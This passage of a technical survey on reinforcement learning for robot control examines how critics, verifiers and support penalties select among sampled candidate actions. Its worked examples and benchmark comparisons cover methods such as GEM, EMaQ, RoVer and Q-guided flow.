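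Hiratsuka and colleagues used a factor of 1.2 for seven of their eight candidates and ordinary noise for the eighth. Like GEM's anchor, that candidate ensures the set includes at least one action from the policy's normal range.

Kim and colleagues measured the tradeoff on recorded data, with ten candidates per state. The best candidate's estimated value was clearly above the average only at temperatures above 2. Temperatures that high were unsafe on the physical robot because they occasionally produced out-of-distribution actions, so the robot trials used 1.5, where the critic's estimates gave little basis for choosing among candidates. An explicit support term might allow higher temperatures by rejecting the candidates furthest out of distribution, but none of these systems has one that designers can adjust after training.

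*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier that scores an action by its predicted closeness to an expert's action and also predicts the direction in which the expert's action lies. *RoVer* then samples new candidates in roughly that direction, which wastes fewer of them than random noise does. But the same verifier also ranks the new candidates, so if it misjudges where the expert's action lies, it may give high scores to the resulting bad candidates.

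### Executing the best candidate or an average

Most of these systems execute the top-ranked candidate, but Hiratsuka and colleagues execute a weighted average of all eight. Each candidate's weight is proportional to:

exp(score / (0.3 · σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the set. A candidate that scores 1σ below the top candidate gets only 3.6% of the top candidate's weight, so the result is usually close to the top candidate. If the second-best candidate is only 0.1σ behind, it gets 72% of that weight, and the robot executes a substantial mixture of candidates.

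Averaging helps when the best candidates are small variations on the same good action, because their random errors partly cancel, but it is dangerous when the candidates are different actions. If a left reach at −1 scored slightly higher than a right reach at +1, the weights would be about 58% and 42%, and the average would be −0.16, close to the bottle. The execution rule thus reintroduces the mode averaging that the proposer avoided. Designers could prevent this by averaging only candidates that are close to the highest-scoring one.

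Hiratsuka and colleagues retrained the policy on either the averaged chunks or the top-ranked ones, which gives some indirect evidence about the two rules. Compared with training on the averaged chunks, training on the top-ranked ones lowered success by 2.8 points when the policy executed a single chunk and raised it by 0.2 points when it averaged eight. The standard errors were 2.0 and 1.8 points, so neither difference is clear.

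### Training the policy on selected actions

Retraining a policy on selected actions is meant to preserve the benefit of selection without repeating the selection at every decision. Hiratsuka and colleagues ran ten episodes per task with eight candidates, kept the successful episodes, and trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the executed action chunks. The update took 200 training steps and changed about 0.37 million parameters.

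For the policy trained for 5,000 steps, single-chunk success rose from 54.1% to 70.6%, a gain about three-quarters as large as the gain from selection. Using eight candidates with the updated policy raised success to 82.3%. Much of the improvement came from training on successful behavior, since using the original policy's own successes, without a verifier, reached 63.7%.

The update is less useful when the policy is already good or almost always fails. For the policy trained for 10,000 steps, single-chunk success rose by 3 points, but success with selection did not improve (90.4% before the update and 89.8% after). On LIBERO-plus, 66 of 140 tasks produced no successful episode to learn from.

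### Keeping the verifier fast

Generating candidates takes time, as the delays measured for SCALE showed, and a large verifier adds more. RoVer's verifier processes the images, instruction and robot state once and reuses the result for every candidate. A policy can save computation in the same way when it generates the candidates. The verifier is also small, with 0.2 billion parameters, of which Dai and colleagues trained 40 million.

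DIVER's classifier scores the internal representation that the policy computes for each action chunk, so it doesn't have to process the images itself. Park and colleagues report that it cuts verifier delay by a factor of more than 700 and raises the success rate by 4.6 points compared with using a vision-language model as the verifier.

Making the verifier 700 times faster speeds up the whole decision by less, because the policy still has to generate the candidates. If generation takes 50 ms and the verifier's delay falls from 700 ms to 1 ms, the total falls from 750 ms to 51 ms, which is about 15 times faster. That is still a large improvement for a robot that has to react to moving objects.

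### Results on physical robots

All the success rates given so far for VGAS and "Verify, Act, Distill" come from simulation, as do MG-Select's kitchen results. Jang and colleagues also tested on a physical robot and report improvements of 28% on tasks like those in training and 35% on unfamiliar ones. These are probably relative gains, like their 168% figure, so 28% could mean a rise from 50% to 64%.

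Park and colleagues tested DIVER on a Franka arm with four tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a drawer. Each task had 24 test episodes, so one episode changes a task's success rate by about 4 percentage points. Dai and colleagues also report that RoVer improved a diffusion policy on a physical robot.

Kim and colleagues' trials are the clearest evidence that selection can also make a physical robot perform worse. A humanoid robot had to twist a light bulb in its socket until it lit up, and they counted the twists. They tested policies from three successive rounds of reinforcement learning, each with eight candidates and a temperature of 1.5.

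Selection reduced the first-round policy's average from 8.5 attempts to 4.9, close to the 4.1 that the third-round policy needed without selection. Ranking therefore achieved much of the improvement that came from two more rounds of training. Drawing 32 candidates gave an average of 5.7 attempts, no better than drawing eight. But selection raised the average by 2.3 attempts for the second-round policy and by 2.2 for the third-round policy.

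Kim and colleagues conclude that sampling helps a partly trained policy explore but moves a well-trained one away from its best actions. This fits the earlier finding that ranking adds little once training has concentrated the proposals on actions the critic rates highly. The noise added by sampling could then do more harm than ranking can offset.

The critic may also have contributed to the decline. Kim and colleagues built it on features from the first-round policy, so it may have been less accurate for later policies. Executing a random candidate at the same temperature would show how much harm the noise does by itself, and retraining the critic for each policy would show how much of the decline came from outdated features.

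## When cautious selection limits return

A selection rule can raise the return and still miss much of the possible gain. The proposer may never generate the good action, the rule may reject it because its cautious score is too low, or the critic may score it about the same as the other candidates. Each problem has a different remedy, so designers need to know which one is occurring.

### Good actions that the proposer never generates

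The theory behind EMaQ shows how much selection can achieve when the critic's values are exact. For a proposer μ and a candidate budget N, Ghasemipour and colleagues define a critic that assumes the policy will again take the best of N samples at the next state:

Q_N(s, a) = r + γ · average of max(Q_N(s′, a₁), …, Q_N(s′, a_N))

Here a₁ to a_N are independent samples from μ. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that:

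- Repeated updates converge to a single solution, which is the true value of the best-of-N policy.
- A larger N never gives a worse policy.
- As N grows, the policy approaches the best one that uses only actions μ can generate, provided μ gives optimal actions some minimum probability in every state.

The second result holds because adding a sample to a set can't lower its maximum. Updating Q_N with N + 1 samples therefore leaves every value the same or higher, and further updates keep raising the values until they reach Q_{N+1}. The result requires a critic trained for the same N that the policy uses. In the earlier example of the firm and loose grips, the critic was trained for N = 1, and the return fell once N passed 2.

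They also derive a bound on the loss from using a finite N. If μ generates an optimal action with probability at least p in every state, all N samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^N, and:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · (1 − p)^N · range of possible returns

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the bound falls to 1% of the range when N is about 9,200. At N = 1,024, the bound is about 36 times the range, so it provides no useful guarantee.

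The bound is a worst case, but a direct calculation also shows how hard rare actions are to find. An action with probability 0.001 has a 64% chance of appearing among 1,024 samples (1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64). If a task needs such an action at each of ten independent steps, the proposer samples it at every step only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 4,600 samples per step. Making the action ten times as common works about as well as drawing ten times as many samples. With p = 0.01, 1,024 samples per step would almost always be enough.

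A small N is sometimes enough. Using data from a randomly moving simulated cheetah, Ghasemipour and colleagues sampled five random actions per step and took the one their critic rated highest. The return rose from 0 to about 2,000.

In AntMaze, EMaQ scored 91 and 94 on the two datasets for the smallest maze but 0 on all four for the larger mazes, at every N tested. Wang and colleagues list a score of 84.5 on one of those four, antmaze-medium-play, for IDQL, which also ranks an imitator's samples. Unless the two papers used very different versions of the data, that dataset contained good enough actions, and the failure came from EMaQ's proposer or critic.

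Designers can't judge a proposer by its return without selection. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared two kinds of imitator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns a random code into an action, and an autoregressive model, which generates an action one coordinate at a time. The two performed almost identically without selection, but with it the VAE did much worse in most tasks, and its return never rose steadily with N. They suspect that the autoregressive model captured the recorded actions more accurately, so the critic had fewer unfamiliar actions to score.

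One remedy is therefore a more accurate imitator. Another is training the proposer to favor highly rated actions, which carries the risks described earlier. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried training a second proposer on the winning candidates and sampling from both, but saw no noticeable gain. They suggest their tasks may have been too simple to need the second proposer.

### Good actions that the score rejects

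Suppose the proposer supplies a rare action a and a common action b. With LCB standing for the lower confidence bound, GEM's score prefers the rare action only if:

LCB(a) − LCB(b) > w · (z(b) − z(a))

Suppose the rare reach has a critic mean of 12, a disagreement of 1.5 and z = −2.5, while the common reach has a mean of 10, a disagreement of 0.5 and z = 0.5. With λ = 1, the lower confidence bounds are 10.5 and 9.5, so the rare reach leads by 1 point. It needs a lead of more than 3 points to win at w = 1 and more than 1.2 points at w = 0.4, so it loses in both cases and would win only if w were below about 0.33.

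Both penalties contribute to this result. With λ = 0, the rare reach would lead by 2 points and win at w = 0.4. Because λ works partly as a second support term, the score can penalize the same rarity twice. Rejecting the rare reach lowers return by 2 points if its true return is 12 and the other reach's is 10, but raises it by 2 points if the rare reach's true return is 8.

Drawing more candidates can make this problem worse. Suppose one candidate's log-density is 10 below the average of the others, which have a standard deviation of 1. In a set of nine candidates, the outlier raises the standard deviation to about 3.3, so its estimated value must exceed a typical candidate's by about 3.0w for it to be selected. In a set of 1,024, it barely affects the standard deviation, and the required difference rises to about 9.5w. A larger N therefore makes the proposer more likely to sample a single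 rare action, but also raises the estimated value that action needs to be selected.

Removing GEM's support term had opposite effects on two tasks, with the same trained networks and 1,024 candidates:

| Task | Full score | Change without support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 6.00 | +68.14 | 74.14 |
| maze2d-umaze | 154.13 | −154.13 | 0.00 |

In AntMaze, the proposer already generated good actions, and the critics ranked them well enough to reach a score of 74. Adding the support term led the program to choose other actions. In Maze2D, the critics overrated some actions so badly that the policy failed completely without the support term to exclude them.

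The AntMaze result probably comes from a single training run. Wang and colleagues ran the ablations on 47 networks. Their comparison of standardized and raw support also used 47, only one of them for AntMaze. The full method scores 82.67 on AntMaze in their main comparison, so support doesn't always limit return on that task. They do acknowledge that cautious selection can limit return when high-reward actions are rare or the behavior model represents them poorly.

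The average z of the selected actions measures how strongly a policy favors typical actions, but not whether this preference lowers its return. The average exceeds 1.8 in five of GEM's 18 tasks, including antmaze-medium-diverse. In the other four, removing support lowered the score by 31 points in one task and changed it by at most 1 point in the rest. Designers can find out whether support is the problem only by lowering w and measuring the return.

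### Saving departures for the states that need them

A fixed w penalizes rare actions in every state, although a task may need one in only a few states. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) instead limits how many times a policy may depart from the recorded behavior.

In a small example grid, an agent has to reach a goal without entering a failure square. The dataset contains two kinds of route, and the shortest path requires switching once from one to the other. A strong constraint at every step could prevent the switch, while a weak one could allow needless departures from the dataset's routes elsewhere. A budget of one departure allows the switch but no further departures.

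Their critic takes the remaining budget b as an input. Its training target is r plus γ times the larger of two values at the next state:

- **Depart:** the value of the best action with a budget of b − 1.
- **Follow:** the value of the recorded behavior with a budget of b.

When b = 0, only the second option remains. At run time, the program makes the same comparison before each action. Suppose the recorded behavior returns 10 points with the mug, and departing from it with an unusual action would add 2 points now and another 5 near the bottle. With one departure left, the robot waits, because departing now gives 12 and waiting gives 15. With two left, it departs both times, because departing now gives 17 and waiting still gives 15.

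Liu and colleagues prove that the exact version of these updates finds the best policy within the budget, and report better overall performance than earlier methods on the D4RL benchmarks. The program counts departures as it acts, so it can't exceed the budget. But the budget doesn't limit how unusual each departure is, so a support term could still help.

A similar rule could work with GEM's score. The program could use a low w for a few decisions per episode, those where a rejected candidate has the largest estimated lead. But very large leads are more likely to be errors. In GEM, w changes only with the time step. Wang and colleagues suggest setting N, λ and w in each state according to uncertainty and support, but they haven't tested this.

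### Critics that can't tell candidates apart

Caution can also come from how the critic is trained. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty, weighted by a coefficient α, that lowers the critic's estimates for random actions and the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones.

Lin and colleagues trained CQL on Cube-Double with several values of α. They kept the policy's training objective the same, so α could affect the policy only through the critic. For each value, they measured success and the share of the policy's actions that fell outside an imitator's reference region, as in their drift experiment.

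The policy's actions were closest to the data at α = 2, but success was highest at α = 10. Above α = 10, success fell and the actions got no closer to the data. Designers who choose the setting with the fewest unusual actions may therefore get a lower return.

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to a penalty so strong that it lowers values broadly and compresses their range, so the critic's values separate good actions from ordinary ones less clearly. This is plausible, but they don't report the range of values at each α. Their CQL policy also outputs a single action, so the test is only indirect evidence of how a critic with compressed values would rank candidate actions.

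Compression alone doesn't change a ranking. If every value shrinks to a tenth of its size, the best candidate still has the highest value. There are two ways it can do harm:

- **The errors may not shrink with the values.** Suppose the candidates' values have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. By the formula from Yu and colleagues given earlier, selection achieves 89% of the possible gain. If the first figure falls to 0.2 and the errors stay the same, it achieves only 20%.
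- **A fixed support weight becomes too strong.** In the earlier example, the rare reach needed a lead of 1.2 points at w = 0.4. If compression cuts a true lead of 5 points to 0.5, the score rejects the better action even though the critic ranks it first.

Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for a surprising result on Puzzle-4x4. When they ranked an imitator's proposals with a plain Q-learning critic, success was 87%, compared with 84% for an IQL critic. The 212.8% gain they highlight for Q-learning is relative to the original IQL policy, which doesn't rank candidates and succeeds 28% of the time. With the same imitator and ranking procedure, the difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the two critics are about equal on this task.

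Their explanation is that IQL averages over recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, whereas Q-learning takes the maximum. Averaging can weaken the signal from rare successes. Suppose 5% of the actions in a state lead to a return of 1 and the rest lead to 0. With τ = 0.9, IQL values the state at:

0.9 · 0.05 / (0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.95) ≈ 0.32

If reaching that state also takes an action with 5% probability under the policy, the state before it gets a value of about 0.10, and the one before that about 0.03. Without discounting, an exact maximum would give all three a value of 1. Enough steps back, the difference in value between a good candidate and an ordinary one may be smaller than the critic's errors.

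Results from the other environments make this doubtful as a general rule. IQL ranked better in four of the six and averaged 68% success, compared with about 62% for Q-learning. One of the four was HumanoidMaze-Medium, where Lin and colleagues used the largest discount factor, 0.995, so distant rewards counted most. If weakened signals were the main problem, Q-learning should have done well there, because taking a maximum preserves the signal from rare successes. But taking a maximum also preserves overestimates, and Q-learning reached 33%, compared with 50% for IQL, with no successes on three of the five goals.

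### Finding the cause

Designers can separate the three problems with good actions that they already know about:

1. Keep some high-return trajectories out of training, and take states and actions from them.
2. In each state, draw the usual N candidates and check whether any of them is close to the recorded action.
3. Add the recorded action to the candidate set, and rank the set by the critics' mean alone.
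4. Rank the same set again with the full score.

| Result | Likely problem | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate is close to the good action | Proposer | A more accurate imitator, a larger N, demonstrations of the missing action, or guidance from the critic |
| The good action ranks high by critic mean but low by the full score | λ or w | Lower weights, weights that vary by state, or a better behavior model |
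| The good action ranks low by critic mean | Critic | Less conservative training, or more data that include failures |

A system can have more than one of these problems at once. If the proposer never generates the good action, lowering w will have no visible effect, even if the score would also have rejected that action.

High-return trajectories can also contain poor actions that turned out well by chance, so designers should look at results over many states. In a simulator, they can test the recorded action and the selected one directly by running each from the same state and comparing their average returns.

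This procedure can't reveal good actions missing from the records. To find them, designers can try every candidate from the same simulated state. They should rerun the candidate with the highest return to confirm the result. If it returns little more than the selected one, ranking these candidates better won't help much.

Designers can find out whether λ or w is the cause by setting them to zero one at a time on the recorded states. Setting w to zero also shows whether the behavior model is the cause. If that model gives a low density to actions that are common in the held-out data, improving it may work as well as lowering w, with less risk.

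### Moving beyond the samples

Ranking can't improve on the best candidate in the set. Q-guided flow (QGF), the method described earlier that Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, can go further because the critic guides each refinement step. If v is the imitator's direction at the unfinished action a_t, the predicted finished action is â = a_t + (1 − t) · v, and the step is:

a ← a_t + (v + g/β)/T

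Here g is the critic's slope at â, and 1/β is the guidance weight. At a weight of zero, the method only imitates.

Suppose an unfinished action is at 0.2 when t = 0.5, the imitator's direction is 0.4, and the critic's estimate is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. The long step predicts a finished action of 0.4, where the critic's slope is 1.2. With a guidance weight of 0.5, the combined direction is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If T = 10, the action moves to 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the imitator alone.

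The method's slope is approximate because it ignores how changing the unfinished action also changes v. Zhou and colleagues found that including this effect made the guidance more sensitive to noise and lowered performance. Predicting the finished action by running all the remaining steps also worked less well than predicting it in one long step. They suggest that the full run keeps the prediction too close to the data, while the long step leaves more freedom to move toward the better kinds of action.

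The QGF experiments covered 20 simulated manipulation tasks, with datasets of 100 million steps and ten training runs per method. Each action was a chunk of five control steps. The table compares QGF with two other methods. EDP is the best of the methods that train the policy with a critic, and QFQL computes the critic's gradient at the unfinished action.

| Environment | QGF | EDP | QFQL |
|---|---|---|---|
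| Cube-triple | 70.1% | 74.3% | 50.3% |
| Cube-quadruple | 6.9% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 47.6% | 38.2% | 33.9% |
| Scene | 87.0% | 78.1% | 86.9% |
| Average | 52.9% | 51.1% | 43.8% |

QGF's lead over EDP is within the reported uncertainty, but QGF achieves its result without training the policy to maximize the critic's estimate. In a separate test on cube-triple, enlarging the networks from 0.8 to 3.2 million parameters raised QGF's success almost fourfold but did not help QAM, another method that trains the policy with a critic. Both QGF and QAM did worse at 12.7 million parameters.

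QGF also did better than taking the best of four samples from the imitator, but taking the best of 16 did about as well as QGF, or slightly better. Ranking four QGF samples matched taking the best of 16 samples from the imitator.

Zhou and colleagues report that best-of-N needs orders of magnitude more computation than QGF, but counting network passes suggests a much smaller difference. Their main tests used ten flow steps, two critics, and policy and critic networks of the same size. Computing a critic's gradient takes roughly two passes, one forward and one backward.

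| Method | Total passes | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 48 | 11 |
| Best of 16 | 192 | 11 |
| QGF | 50 | 30 |
| QGF, best of 4 | 208 | 31 |

By this count, QGF needs about as much computation as the best of four and about a quarter as much as the best of 16. Combining QGF with selection saves no computation compared with the best of 16. QGF's passes have to run one after another, so the best of 16 could produce an action sooner on a GPU with spare capacity. QGF is more attractive when computation or energy is the main limit, or when good actions are too rare to find by sampling. The slopes also take a lot of computation when the critic is large, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

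Guidance also brings back the risk of actions unlike those in the data. In most environments, raising the guidance weight greatly improved success at first, but raising it too far reduced success by pushing actions away from the data.

The critic's own estimate can be misleading, so a rise in it is not evidence that guidance is working. QFQL's guidance produced actions with higher estimated values than QGF or best-of-N did, but its average success was 9 points below QGF's. Its actions were also the furthest from the recorded ones.

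The critic's quality matters more here than the imitator's. Training the critic on half or a quarter of the data lowered success on some tasks, while cutting the imitator's data by the same amounts made little difference. QGF also did much better with an ensemble of ten critics trained on actions sampled from a policy than with its usual IQL critics. Extra data or training time is probably better used on the critic.

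Designers can limit the risk by combining weak guidance with selection. When Zhou and colleagues added best-of-N to QGF, the best guidance weights were 3 to 12.5 times smaller than for QGF alone. But they ranked the actions with the same critic that guided them, so the ranking couldn't correct that critic's mistakes. A support term from a separate behavior model, as in GEM, could be used to reject guided actions that end up far from the data. Its weight would need to be low enough to keep the rare, good actions that the guidance is meant to find.
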